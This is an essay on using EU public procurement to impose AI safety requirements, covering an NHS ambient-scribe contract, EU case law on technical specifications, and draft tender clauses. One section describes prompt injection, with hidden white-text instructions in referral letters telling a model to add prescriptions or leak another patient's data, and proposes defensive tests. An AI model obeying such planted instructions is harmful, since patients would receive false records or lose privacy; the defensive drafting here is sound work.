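# Public procurement as a means of setting safety requirements for AI

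## What is public procurement, and how does a buyer's requirement differ from a law?

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, services and building works by public authorities, such as a ministry ordering laptops or a city hiring a firm to run its buses. Because the money is public, most countries make these buyers follow set procedures. Buyers usually announce what they want, let firms compete, and choose between the offers using criteria they stated in advance. Governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. A buyer can attach conditions to a purchase, and some officials and scholars hope that safety conditions could achieve part of what people usually expect from legislation.

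Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, roughly 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the EU's procurement directives. The Commission counts more than 250,000 such authorities. Under *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the main EU law on public procurement, a public buyer (or "contracting authority") can be the state, a regional or local authority, or a "body governed by public law", which includes many public hospitals. The EU's detailed rules cover only about a quarter of procurement spending. National rules apply to contracts below certain values, but they must also respect the general principles of EU law.

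Total procurement spending is a poor guide to any single buyer's influence. From 2018 to 2023, buyers announced about 198,000 awards a year in the EU's tender journal, worth an average of €616 billion a year, or about €3 million per award. In a piece on government purchases of AI, the Federation of American Scientists found that the median value of more than 600 US state contracts was about $1 million. A buyer spending that amount often deals with a supplier many times its size.

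A good example of public procurement is a public hospital buying software to draft clinical notes. The software transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model (a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text) to draft the note or the letter to the family doctor. Health services call this an ambient scribe. England's National Health Service (NHS) has told its organisations to deploy the technology "at pace", according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

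In January 2026 a hospital trust in Northampton made one such purchase, signing a contract with the London software firm Accurx on behalf of a group of hospitals there and in Leicester. According to the award notice, Northampton General Hospital NHS Trust's *The Provision of an Ambient AI Voice Technology Solution* (2026), the contract is worth £1,881,000 and runs for three years, with an option on a fourth. Tandem Health, whose technology the product uses, announced in *Four-year multi-trust agreement gives 10,000 NHS clinicians access* that more than 10,000 clinicians will get the tool, for around 2.5 million appointments a year. That makes less than £190 per clinician for the whole term. Britain has left the EU and has its own procurement law, but a French or German hospital would go through much the same steps.

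NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists hazards that are fairly mundane but still serious. A note may lack critical information. The product may mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. It may work poorly with some accents or speech disorders, and attackers can plant instructions that make a language model reveal personal data.

### The stages of a purchase

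According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a purchase generally begins when an agency identifies a need. The hospital can make its first safety demand at this stage by ruling out some uses of the tool. A scribe that only summarises what doctor and patient said carries less risk than one that also suggests a diagnosis, and excluding the second kind costs nothing this early. NHS England tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use. It also limits pilots to four months so that nobody can use a trial to avoid the rules.

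Next the buyer may consult potential suppliers. When University Hospitals Birmingham did so in 2026, it told them that it wanted mature products with evidence of use in health care, preferably in acute hospitals, according to the health technology outlet HTN. A hospital can learn from these consultations what it can realistically ask for, but it is learning from firms that would like the tender to suit their own products.

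Next comes the technical specification, the part of the tender that states what the product must be or do. The buyer rejects any offer that fails to meet it. In *Tender-20123*, for an AI scribe, Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, required that clinicians be able to review and edit each note and that the product process diverse accents and medical slang. These work as safety requirements whether or not the tender labels them that way. European law limits how a buyer may word a specification, especially where the wording would favour one supplier.

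At the selection stage, the buyer assesses the bidder rather than the product described in the specification, checking whether the firm has the staff, finances and record to do the job. A hospital can ask at this stage for a security certificate or a named clinical safety officer, both of which appear on the checklist that Accurx publishes for hospital customers. Another organisation may already have done part of the vetting. Northampton, for example, held its competition among suppliers on a standing list run by a central government purchasing body. NHS England also keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their entries are complete.

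The buyer then scores the valid offers on its award criteria. Northampton received five tenders and gave quality 60% of the marks, cost 30% and "social value" (wider benefits to the community) 10%. When safety is scored rather than required by the specification, a bidder can compensate for weak safety with other strengths. Suppose safety accounts for 10 of the 60 quality marks. A firm that earns only five of them can make up the other five with a low enough price. But scoring can also reward a supplier for exceeding the minimum, which a pass-or-fail specification cannot. According to the European Commission's evaluation, however, the European Court of Auditors found that few procedures use criteria other than price.

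The last stage is the contract and its performance. Contract performance clauses set duties that the winner must meet for as long as the contract runs. They matter more for AI than for desks because the supplier will keep changing the product after the hospital has signed. NHS England suggests terms on availability (such as 99.9% of the time), response times, software updates and training. A hospital could also require the supplier to report serious errors within a fixed number of days, or to give warning before the model changes. Somebody then has to check whether the supplier complies, and NHS England advises hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer's.

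Not every purchase follows this process. An agency may go straight to one supplier, which Americans call sole-source procurement, but it then can't threaten to choose another. Writers at Tech Policy Press warn that attempts to reform AI purchasing will fall short if they ignore how officials actually make these decisions.

Governments also use the same stages for purposes unrelated to safety. US agencies give certain preferences to firms owned by women, members of minorities or veterans, and many governments favour environmentally friendly products. Some use their purchasing to favour domestic suppliers or to press their political wishes on the firms they buy from. A single clause can combine such aims with a safety requirement, and the word "safety" or "security" in its title does not show which of them it serves.

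### Who stands behind the product

A developer trains a language model. A product firm builds a tool on top of it, such as an AI scribe with note templates and a link to the patient record. The hospital uses the tool and often has a contract only with the product firm.

In Northampton's case the chain is longer. According to Davies's *Privacy and Security*, on Accurx's support pages, Accurx engages the Swedish firm Tandem Health to provide the scribe, and Tandem uses ElevenLabs, a speech technology company, for the transcription. The AI models come through Microsoft's cloud service Azure, according to Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors*. On a help page for clinicians, Tandem named OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model it was mainly using and said it constantly evaluates newer ones. OpenAI decided how that model should behave. Probably four contracts connect the hospital to OpenAI, and the hospital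 is a party to one of them.

The hospital's demand on Accurx therefore applies to firms further down the chain only if each firm writes it into its contract with the next. Accurx generally does this for data protection, requiring its subcontractors to make the same promises it has made. For the quality of the notes, it relies on Tandem. Accurx tells its users that Tandem audits the outputs and tests any change to the AI.

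A supplier's promise to give notice of new subcontractors may not cover a change of AI model. Accurx promises customers at least thirty days' notice before it adds or replaces a subcontractor that handles personal data. But Microsoft is already on Tandem's list of subcontractors, so the list would stay the same if Tandem swapped one Azure-hosted model for another. A promise like Accurx's would then give the hospital no warning, even though the notes might come out differently. A hospital that wants notice of model changes has to ask for it in its own contract.

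Other public bodies deal with a developer directly, or both directly and through another company. The US Department of Defense had an agreement with the developer Anthropic worth up to $200 million before the two fell out in early 2026, and it also used Anthropic's model inside a system from the software company Palantir. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that each side's rights depend on who holds the contract and how the model reaches its user.

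### A purchase requirement beside a law

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" because the rules come from agreements between the government and individual vendors, rather than from statutes as one would expect. The term also fits civilian purchasing. Sanchez-Graells's *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the British government has left public-sector AI to regulation by contract, based on thin guidance.

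The scribe may have to comply with a law as well as the buyer's requirements. Software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device, and Tandem treats its product as one in the lowest risk class.

Medical device law binds every manufacturer that sells a device in the country, whoever the customer is. The hospital's terms bind only the hospital and Accurx, so a private clinic that buys the same scribe gets whatever terms it negotiates. But a contract can also cover products outside the law. Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker declares, and a purely administrative product may not qualify. When a central authority prescribes one clause for all its agencies, the clause's reach is closer to a law's, although a firm can still avoid it by not selling to the government.

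The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the device rules, and manufacturers have to report serious incidents to it, but only the hospital can hold Accurx to the contract. Sanchez-Graells (2024) observes in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* that this job tends to fall to the unit that uses the tool, not to the people who negotiated the terms. That unit has its own targets, so a clinic with a long waiting list may well accept a few more errors if the scribe saves each doctor an hour a day.

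If a manufacturer breaks the device rules, the regulator can order it to take the product off the market. A buyer's strongest sanction is to reject the offer before signing a contract. After signing, it can use the remedies in the contract, usually a reduced fee, damages or termination. Termination would leave 10,000 clinicians typing their notes again, so the threat probably becomes less credible as they come to depend on the tool. The patient is hardly better off whether or not the buyer terminates. NHS England warns that a hospital may remain liable for harm from an AI product, because it cannot transfer its duty of care to a supplier. The hospital can try to recover any compensation it pays from the supplier, but its success depends a good deal on how well the liability clause is drafted.

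The last difference is who has a say. A legislature debates a bill in public, and the people it would affect can object. The buyer and bidders settle the terms of a purchase, usually without input from patients. Tillipman's example is OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which the parties negotiated in a few days. After a public backlash, the company announced amendments on social media, without any formal review. A buyer's terms can also work against safety. In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which meant removing restrictions that vendors had imposed on their own models.

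Still, some of these choices could hardly be written into a statute. Sanchez-Graells gives the example of accuracy. No legislator could sensibly fix one figure, say 90%, for every use of a technology, because errors matter more in some places than in others and greater accuracy can mean giving up other things, such as the ability to explain a result. Somebody has to decide what is good enough for a particular clinic. Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), count that as an advantage of contracts, since an agency can fit the terms to each use and revise them as the technology changes. Sanchez-Graells sees it as a weakness, because buyer and supplier must negotiate the figure again and again, and the supplier knows more, has more money and largely assesses itself. He would have an independent authority oversee such purchases.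 Both sides agree that these decisions must be made case by case, but they disagree about whether an ordinary public buyer is competent to make them.

### Two ways a requirement could improve safety

The more direct way is to protect the people whom the public body serves. Ben Dor and Coglianese describe a Texas school district that used scores from a private firm's algorithm to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The firm refused to disclose its method, claiming trade secrecy, and a federal court found enough in the teachers' complaint to send it to trial. A clause in the purchase contract could have obliged the firm to disclose enough for teachers to check their scores. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a right to see error rates for patients with different accents. Neither term would require the supplier to change anything for its other customers.

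The other way is that it does change something for them. Large contractors may find it cheaper to build all their systems to one standard than to keep a separate version for the government, and Ben Dor and Coglianese write that government contracts had this effect on data encryption and energy-efficient building. How likely this is with the scribe depends on the requirement. Accurx or Tandem can build a screen on which the doctor must approve each note before it enters the record, and once it exists they lose little by giving it to every surgery in the country. But OpenAI trains the underlying model, and a £1.9 million contract several firms removed from OpenAI gives Northampton almost no influence over that training.

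## What did European procurement rules do to national technical standards?

European public buyers were writing technical requirements into tenders long before they bought AI. Many of these requirements referred to national standards, in which a country's standards body specifies, for example, the dimensions of a water pipe and how to test it. From 1971 the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, limited how buyers could use such standards. These limits are an awkward precedent for AI because, although they also involved public money, technical detail and safety, the Community introduced them mainly to restrict what buyers could demand.

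### Two complaints in the 1985 White Paper

By the 1980s the member states had long since abolished customs duties between themselves, but other trade barriers had multiplied. The European Commission's *White Paper on the completion of the internal market* (1985), a programme for a single market by the end of 1992, blamed this on governments that had tried to protect their own industries during the recession.

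The Commission complained that public authorities tended to keep their contracts within their own country. It wanted to tighten the existing procurement directives and extend them to water, energy, transport and telecommunications, so that foreign firms could compete for public contracts.

The Commission's concern with technical barriers covered all products, regardless of who bought them. Countries had adopted different product standards to protect health, safety, the environment or consumers, and a manufacturer that had to meet each standard separately lost the economies of scale of a large market. Because the purposes of these national laws were "more often than not identical", the Commission proposed that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be free to circulate in all the others.

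Both passages are in the White Paper's part on technical barriers, which may be why people confuse them. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, does link the two subjects. Europe's priorities that summer, it says, included common standards for major new technologies "in order to open up public purchasing".

### The pipes at Dundalk

In March 1986 the council of Dundalk, an Irish town of about 30,000 people, invited tenders for a water main. Clause 4.29 of the specification required asbestos cement pipes to carry a certificate of compliance with Irish Standard 188 from the Irish standards institute. An Irish contractor, P. J. Walls, submitted three offers. The cheapest used pipes from Uralita, a Spanish manufacturer that the institute had not approved, and was cheaper than the other two only because the pipes cost less. The council's engineers told Walls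 there was no point in coming to the interview without proof that the institute had approved the pipe maker.

The case file of *Commission v Ireland* (1988) shows that the technical difference between the Irish and international pipe standards was small. The Irish standard fixed a pipe's outside diameter and let the manufacturer choose the inside diameter. The international standard, ISO 160, which standards bodies in eight Community countries had approved, fixed the inside diameter and left the outside free. In one strength class, Uralita's pipe had an outside diameter of 769 millimetres, while the Irish standard required 761. An inspection company found that the pipes met the Irish requirements for mechanical strength. Uralita said it could make pipes to the Irish dimensions, but it lacked the right tooling, and the pipes would be thicker than necessary and cost more.

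The only firm with the certificate for pipes of the size Dundalk needed was Tegral Pipes of Drogheda, also in Ireland. The clause therefore reserved the supply of these pipes for an Irish manufacturer without mentioning nationality. To compete, a foreign firm would have had to retool for one small market and apply to an institute in the buyer's country. Contractors who read the clause would also have seen no point in pricing imported pipes.

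Walls and Uralita complained to the Commission, which took Ireland to the European Court of Justice. The procurement directive exempted water services, so the Court found that Ireland had not breached it, even though Ireland had advertised the tender in the Community's Official Journal as though the directive applied. But the Court found that Ireland had breached Article 30 of the Community's founding treaty, which prohibited measures that hindered imports between member states.

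Ireland argued that new pipes had to fit the existing network, and that compliance with another standard, even an international one, would not rule out technical difficulties. A buyer of AI might well make both arguments today. The judges answered that the complaint was about the refusal to check whether pipes without the Irish certificate met the technical requirements, not about the requirements themselves. If the council had added the words "or equivalent" after the standard, it could have examined Uralita's pipes, and presumably could still have rejected them if they did not fit.

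Ireland also argued that the standard protected public health by keeping asbestos fibres out of the drinking water. But the same clause separately required a bituminous coating on both sides of every pipe, and Ireland had not explained why the coating was not enough. Ireland could therefore keep the safety requirement but not the national certificate that went with it.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1987), an earlier ruling in the case, states the principle most clearly. The Court's president accepted that a buyer may require compliance with a technical standard, even a national one, to ensure that materials are suitable and safe. But the buyer may not use that standard to exclude, without examination, an offer based on another member state's standard that gives equivalent guarantees of safety, performance and reliability.

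That ruling concerned an interim order, and the Commission lost on the order itself. The president had frozen the award in February 1987 but lifted the freeze a month later, because Dundalk had suffered years of water rationing and the shortage was a fire hazard. The final judgment came eighteen months after that, and Ireland was free to sign the contract in the meantime. A supplier shut out by an unlawful specification may therefore lose the contract even if the court later rules against the specification.

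### UNIX at the weather station

The Dutch case is closer to AI because it concerned software. In December 1991 the Dutch government's purchasing centre invited tenders for the supply and maintenance of a meteorological station. Its terms required the operating system (the basic software that runs a computer) to be UNIX, developed at Bell Laboratories in the United States, and did not add "or equivalent".

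In the European Court of Justice case *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1995), the Dutch government argued that it did not need to add "or equivalent" after UNIX in a tender, because people in information technology treated UNIX as a generally recognised specification. It also pointed out, reasonably, that the Commission had since asked for UNIX in a tender of its own. The judges replied that a breach by the Commission could not excuse one by the Netherlands. Both sides agreed that UNIX had not been standardised and was the name of a specific make of product. The judges therefore found that leaving out "or equivalent" could deter firms with similar systems from bidding and hinder imports, which breached both the directive on supply contracts and Article 30.

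The remedy came late in this case too. The Commission faxed its objections to the purchasing centre on 29 June 1992, just after the centre had signed the contract, and the judgment followed in January 1995.

Buyers often name a familiar product for innocent reasons. They know it works, and a neutral description takes time and skill to write. Buyers of language models face the same temptation. A hospital would repeat the Dutch mistake if it asked for a particular developer's model by name because its doctors had tried it and liked it. It would repeat the Irish mistake if it accepted no evidence except a certificate from one national testing body.

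Some governments favoured domestic goods and labour more openly. Denmark invited tenders for a large public works contract on condition that the contractor use Danish materials, labour and equipment as far as possible. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1993 that this was also unlawful (*Case C-243/89*). An open preference like this is easy to recognise, whereas a standard can have much the same effect while looking like ordinary engineering.

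### From a prohibition to a duty

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, passed its first rules for building contracts in July 1971. One directive (Council of the European Communities, 1971) opened public works to firms from other member states and cited an earlier declaration that specifications should not contain "any discriminatory clause". Article 10 of its companion, *Council Directive 71/305/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1971), sets out the details.

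Article 10 allowed buyers to define what they wanted by referring to national standards. But unless the subject of the contract justified it, they could not name a particular make, source or process if doing so favoured or eliminated certain firms. The same prohibition covered trade marks, patents and types. A buyer that could not otherwise describe the work precisely enough could name a product if it added "or equivalent". The Council evidently thought the article important, since it applied the article even to urgent and secret contracts that were exempt from the directive's other rules.

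Read literally, the directive required the words "or equivalent" only after makes and types, so a buyer could cite a national standard without them. In the Dundalk case, the judges closed much of this gap by expecting the words after the Irish standard too, and by relying on the treaty, which applied even where the directive did not.

The rules for goods followed five years later in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 77/62/EEC* (1976). A buyer who cited standards was to prefer binding Community standards, then other European ones, then international ones, and finally those of its own country. But the text called this order only "appropriate", which is weak language for a directive. The Council repeated the ban on naming makes and sources. It excluded telecommunications services, and until 1981 it let buyers of data-processing equipment skip the normal competitive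 procedures, though not the rules on specifications.

In March 1988 the Council amended the supply directive and turned the preference into a duty. Buyers now had to define their specifications by reference to European standards, or to national standards that implemented them, where these existed. There were exceptions, such as when new equipment would not work with what the buyer already owned. National technical rules that had the force of law also took precedence over the duty, as long as they were compatible with Community law. Under the part of the British government's 1991 regulations on supply contracts headed *Technical Specifications*, a buyer could still use British standards if no European specification covered the goods, but had to prefer those that implemented international standards.

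The Council revised the works directive in the same spirit with Directive 89/440 (1989), explaining in the recitals that the technical rules had to fit "the new Community policy on standards". In 1990 it brought water, energy, transport and telecommunications under their own procurement rules, so a council in Dundalk's position could no longer rely on the exemption for water. Directives adopted in 1993 consolidated most of these rules.

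A buyer in 1993 could therefore still set demanding requirements, but it had to use European standards where it could and let suppliers show that a different solution did the same job. EU law now states the duty to accept equivalents for standards generally, but buyers still forget it. *From Belgian sewers to Bulgarian kerbstones*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, describes a Bulgarian municipality that left the words "or equivalent" out of a tender for road works. The body that administered its EU funding cut the grant, and the municipality challenged the cut in court.

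### Cassis de Dijon and the New Approach

Procurement rules bind public buyers. The Community used two other methods to deal with the larger problem of national laws that kept products out of a country altogether.

Mutual recognition, the principle that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed on sale in the others, goes back to the European Court of Justice's 1979 judgment on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. A German retailer wanted to import the liqueur, which contained 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. Germany defended the rule partly by arguing that weak spirits might lead people into the habit of drinking. The Court ruled that a country could keep a rule that blocked imports only if it was necessary for an aim such as public health or consumer protection, and that in this case a label stating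 the alcohol content would be enough.

The reasoning in Cassis resembles that in the Dundalk case, and both rest on Article 30. But Cassis concerned a law that applied to every shop in Germany, while the Dundalk clause applied to one water main. Mutual recognition also does not oblige a public body to buy anything. A French product that is lawful everywhere can still lose a German tender because it is too expensive or does not meet the buyer's needs.

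Mutual recognition also leaves a country free to block a product where a real difference in protection justifies it. The Community needed common rules for those cases, which it had been bad at making. Ministers had tried to agree on the technical details of each product themselves. According to the Commission's own brochure *Europe without frontiers* (European Communities, 1987), these discussions often stalled.

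In May 1985 the Council adopted the New Approach. Legislators would set only the essential requirements, mostly on safety, that a product had to meet before anyone could sell it, and the European standards bodies would work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. These standards were voluntary, but authorities had to presume that a product made to them met the law. A manufacturer that used another method had to prove that the result was as safe. For many products, the manufacturer declares compliance by putting the CE marking on them.

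For example, the law required that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow, but it did not say how small that was. A European standard set the size with a test cylinder, and a part that fits inside it fails. The Council took a less direct approach to building materials. The construction products directive (1988) applied the essential requirements to the finished building, and standards writers had to work out what those requirements implied for each material in it.

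### Who decided how safe a product had to be?

The texts mostly support the reading that procurement law restrained buyers, while safety levels came from legislation. Article 10 of the 1971 directive and its counterpart for goods concern how a buyer describes what it wants, and neither contains a strength, dose or failure rate. The New Approach laws determined what anybody could sell, whether to a hospital or to a private household.

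Dundalk's council set its own safety requirement when it asked for coated pipes, and the judges did not object. Buyers could still require more safety in what they bought, provided they let every supplier show that it could meet the requirement and did not treat their own country's certificate as the only proof.

After 1988 the rules also gave manufacturers a reason to adopt European standards, because thousands of public buyers were legally obliged to cite them. The Community relied on this in information technology, where it tried to spread a family of networking standards through public purchasing, and in aviation. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/65/EEC* (1993), on "compatible technical specifications for the procurement of air-traffic-management equipment", required buyers of such equipment to use specifications agreed at European level, so that the systems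 of neighbouring countries would work together.

The air traffic directive is probably the best European precedent for using public purchasing to spread a technical requirement, but it has limits as a precedent for AI. It aimed at compatibility, and the customers for air traffic control systems are mostly public bodies or firms under close public control, so public purchasing covered nearly the whole market. Public buyers have a far smaller share of the market for language models. The EU also gave up the method. In 2004 a regulation replaced the directive with essential requirements for the air traffic network itself, following the New Approach.

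Legislators set the aims, but engineers in private standards bodies wrote most of the numerical requirements. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a dispute between two Irish firms over building material, the European Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body drafts it. So legislators and standards bodies set the safety level together. Public buyers could take part in standards committees, but they did not set the level for the market through tenders.

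Nothing in this history rules out a hospital demanding a safer AI scribe for its own patients, but there is little support in it for the hope that tenders can replace a missing safety law. The duty to accept equivalents worked best where somebody could compare the alternatives. An inspector can measure a pipe and test its strength in an afternoon. Comparing two AI developers' safety tests is harder, and a buyer that cannot do it may accept a weak equivalent or, just as likely, reject a good one.

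### Did foreign suppliers get in?

The early results were poor. *Public Works and Public Supply Contracts* (1988), a report by a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, was published the day before the Dundalk judgment and concluded that the directives had not opened procurement to Community-wide competition "to any marked degree". Ireland's Department of Finance had told the committee that the rules had many loopholes and that some countries discriminated against foreign bidders without openly breaking the rules. According to Commission figures in the report, governments used open or restricted competitive procedures for only 20% of their contracts in 1982.

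In a 1987 brochure, the Commission estimated that restrictions on public contracts cost 40 billion ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro), more than three times its figure for customs formalities. The estimate was rough, and the brochure was meant to win support for the single market. Still, the problem persisted after the reforms. In its consultation document *Public Procurement in the European Union* (1996), the Commission valued public purchases at some 720 billion ECU a year and warned that much of the potential for growth and jobs would remain "largely unexploited" unless governments removed the barriers to cross-border trade.

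More recent figures are no better. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2023 that buyers awarded only about 5% of contracts directly to firms from another member state. Competition had also weakened between 2011 and 2021, as the average number of bidders per procedure fell from 5.7 to 3.2 and the share of procedures with a single bidder rose from 23.5% to 41.8%. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that the current directives had only partly achieved their aims.

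These numbers are weak evidence about technical standards in particular. A Portuguese builder may ignore a Finnish tender because of the language, the distance or the size of the contract, even if the specification is neutral. The Auditors' figure also classifies contracts by the nationality of the winning firm, not by the origin of what it delivers. If Dundalk had accepted the Spanish pipes, the contract would still have counted as an award to an Irish company, P. J. Walls. Software makes this mismatch more common. Northampton's scribe contract went to a London firm, but the product relies on Swedish technology and an American language model.

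## How can a European public buyer write an AI safety requirement into a tender?

Suppose a public hospital in Lyon wants to buy an AI scribe like Northampton's and wants the tender to cover safety. EU law gives it a good deal of freedom to do this. Annex VII of Directive 2014/24/EU includes safety and performance among the characteristics a technical specification may define, along with test methods. The hospital can therefore specify both the result it expects and how it will test the scribe.

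### The rules on specifications, proof and scoring

Article 42 of the European Union directive gives a buyer four ways to write a specification. First, the buyer can describe performance, such as the highest error rate it will accept, precisely enough for bidders to know what they have to supply. "Must cope with different accents" is probably too vague. Second, it can cite technical standards, starting with European ones and using purely national ones only if nothing else exists, and it must add "or equivalent". Third, it can describe performance and name a standard as one accepted way of showing it. For example, a hospital can require that a doctor with poor sight be able to use the screens, and presume that a product built to the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 meets this requirement. Fourth, it can cite standards for some features and describe performance for others, which would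 probably suit an AI scribe best.

If the hospital cites a standard, it has to accept equivalents, as in the Dundalk case, but the bidder has to prove equivalence. If it describes performance, a bidder may rely on a European or international standard that covers the same point, but must still prove that the product meets the hospital's figure. The hospital may name a particular make only in narrow circumstances. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Court clarifies technical specification rules* (2026) describes a 2026 case about a Romanian hospital's surgical robot in which the European Court of Justice restated those circumstances.

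Under Article 44, the hospital can ask for a test report or certificate from an accredited testing body, and must accept one from an equivalent body. If a bidder could not get such a report in time through no fault of its own, the hospital must accept other evidence that proves the product meets the requirement, such as the manufacturer's technical file. This exception may well apply to most bids for AI scribes, because few laboratories are likely to offer the test.

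Article 43 deals with labels, such as an ecolabel on copier paper. A buyer can require a label in the specification, the award criteria or the performance clauses, as Giosa (2026) notes, but the label's criteria must be objective and concern only what the buyer is purchasing. The criteria must also be set through an open procedure by a third party that the applicant does not control. A "responsible AI" badge that a software firm awards to its own products would not qualify.

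Article 67 governs how the hospital scores bids. The hospital must publish its award criteria and normally their weights, and it must be able to verify the information bidders provide. It may award the contract on price alone unless national law forbids that. Article 70 allows clauses on how the contract is performed if they concern the purchase and appear in the tender documents. The hospital therefore has to decide which safety duties to impose on the supplier before it sees any offers, because it cannot freely add them once it has picked a winner.

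Anything the scribe must be able to do on the day of the offer belongs in the specification. The supplier's later conduct fits better in a performance clause, and award criteria suit qualities that the hospital would pay extra for but does not need. The five requirements below follow that division. Their figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would first have to find out what current products can achieve.

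### Invented clinical facts

Language models sometimes produce statements that have no basis in what they were given, which developers call hallucination. In a clinical note this could be an allergy that nobody mentioned. The hospital might write:

> The bidder must run its product on the hospital's test set of 1,000 simulated consultations in French, using the version and settings it would deliver. No more than 10 notes may contain an invented clinical fact, meaning a symptom, diagnosis, medicine, dose, allergy, test result or treatment plan that nobody in the consultation stated. No more than 30 notes may omit a fact that the hospital marked in advance as essential. Two clinicians will judge each note without knowing which product wrote it, and a third will settle disagreements.

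This is a performance specification. It limits omissions because a supplier could otherwise reduce inventions by making the notes shorter. Each bidder would submit its notes and a record of the software version as evidence. Actors can play the consultations to avoid using real patients' data, and some actors should have strong accents or speech disorders. The hospital should publish the scoring rules and a few sample consultations but keep the other consultations secret until the test, or bidders will tune their products to them.

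Northampton's group has 2.5 million appointments a year, so even a 1% limit would allow 25,000 notes with an invented fact before any doctor corrected them.

Chance also affects the result more than a buyer might expect. A product with a true error rate of 1.5%, when the limit is 1%, will still pass this test more than one time in ten. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the hospital would have to fail any product with more than four faulty notes. But then a product with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail more than half the time. Chance could also explain the difference between a bidder with 6 faulty notes and one with 9, so the hospital should not give the first more award points.

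A larger test set would help, but clinicians would have to read more notes. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every note, testing five bidders on 1,000 notes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Having every bidder submit its own results, and repeating the test only on the leading offer before signing, would take less time. The hospital would have to announce this in the tender documents and be ready to reject the leading bidder if it failed the repeat test.

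### Instructions hidden in documents

A scribe that also reads referral letters has a weakness that ordinary software mostly lacks. Somebody can put a sentence into a letter, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling the language model to add a prescription or to reveal another patient's details. The model may follow it, because it receives its instructions and the letter as text and has no reliable way to separate them. A draft requirement could read:

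> The product must treat letters, attachments and recorded speech as material to summarise, not as instructions. While processing them, it must be unable to open another patient's record, send data outside the hospital's systems or change a prescription. In a test with 300 documents that contain hidden instructions, none may cause a false medicine, dose or allergy to appear in a note. The bidder must give the hospital's security testers two weeks of access to the product to devise new attacks.

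The requirement combines a design limit with a performance test, and both belong in the specification. To show that it meets the design limit, a bidder would supply a diagram of the system and a list of everything the model can read, send or alter, both of which a competent engineer can check. For the performance test, the bidder would supply the results and access to the system.

The design limit is probably more useful than the test. If a product resists all 300 documents, the hospital can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1% of similar ones. But an attacker will also try other kinds of documents, and can keep trying until one works. A successful attack does less harm if the model cannot send data anywhere. However, this limit also excludes useful products, such as a scribe that books follow-up appointments itself. A bidder might offer other protection, such as a screen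 on which the doctor confirms each action. The hospital should let bidders prove that such an alternative is equally safe, and decide beforehand what evidence it will accept.

If the testers find a flaw in one product but not in another during the two weeks of testing, they may simply have thought of a better test for the first one. The hospital could require the supplier to fix the flaw before delivery rather than reject the offer, provided that it announced this rule and applied it to every bidder.

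### Logs

> For each note, the product must record the time, the user, the versions of the speech and language models, the draft, and the changes the clinician made before approving it. The hospital must be able to export these records in an open format without the supplier's help. The supplier must keep them for two years, then delete them, and may not use them for any other purpose.

The ability to keep and export logs is a feature of the product, so it belongs in the specification. The supplier's duties on how long to keep the logs and what it may do with them belong in a performance clause. A bidder can easily prove that the product has the feature by demonstrating it and providing a sample export, but it can only support the duties by showing its retention settings and promising to keep to them.

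Without the original draft, nobody can tell whether the scribe or the doctor introduced an error. But the logs are a second store of confidential patient data, as attractive to thieves as the notes. Doctors may also object, with some reason, that a record of every correction lets managers measure how carefully each doctor reads. The hospital should agree with its staff on who may see the logs before it publishes the tender.

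The model version may be hard to obtain, because a supplier that rents a language model through a cloud service may see only a general name while the developer updates the model behind it. The supplier then has to choose a fixed version, if the cloud service offers one.

### Notice before the model changes

> The supplier must notify the hospital at least 30 days before it changes the speech model, the language model or its standing instructions to either, if the change could alter the content of notes. The notice must include the new version's results on a fresh set of test consultations. If the new version exceeds the limits in the specification, the hospital may refuse it. The supplier may make an urgent security repair at once but must report it within two working days.

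This is a performance clause, though the hospital could also give award points for longer notice. A bidder's best evidence is a copy of the terms on which it obtains the model, because it would struggle to promise 30 days' notice if the developer gives it only 10. The bidder should also explain how it would produce the new test results, including who would judge the notes.

The right to refuse is limited because developers retire old models. Once the one Lyon uses is gone, the hospital must accept the new one or stop using the scribe. Keeping an old version may not be safer anyway, since newer models often make fewer mistakes. The clause also relies on the supplier to decide which changes "could alter the content of notes". A careless supplier will report almost nothing, while a cautious one will report every reworded instruction until the hospital stops reading the notices.

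The clause also matters in procurement law, because a buyer that changes a contract too much after signing may have to hold a new competition. Article 72 of the directive exempts changes that the original documents provided for in clear and precise terms, as Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) explains. If the tender describes how the supplier may replace the model, a competitor will find it harder to argue that the replacement amounts to a new contract.

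### Incident reports

> The supplier must report within 72 hours of learning that the product disclosed patient data to the wrong person, followed a hidden instruction, or contributed or could have contributed to serious harm to a patient. The supplier must also report such incidents at other customers that use the same product, without naming the customer. Within 30 days the supplier must explain the cause and what it has changed.

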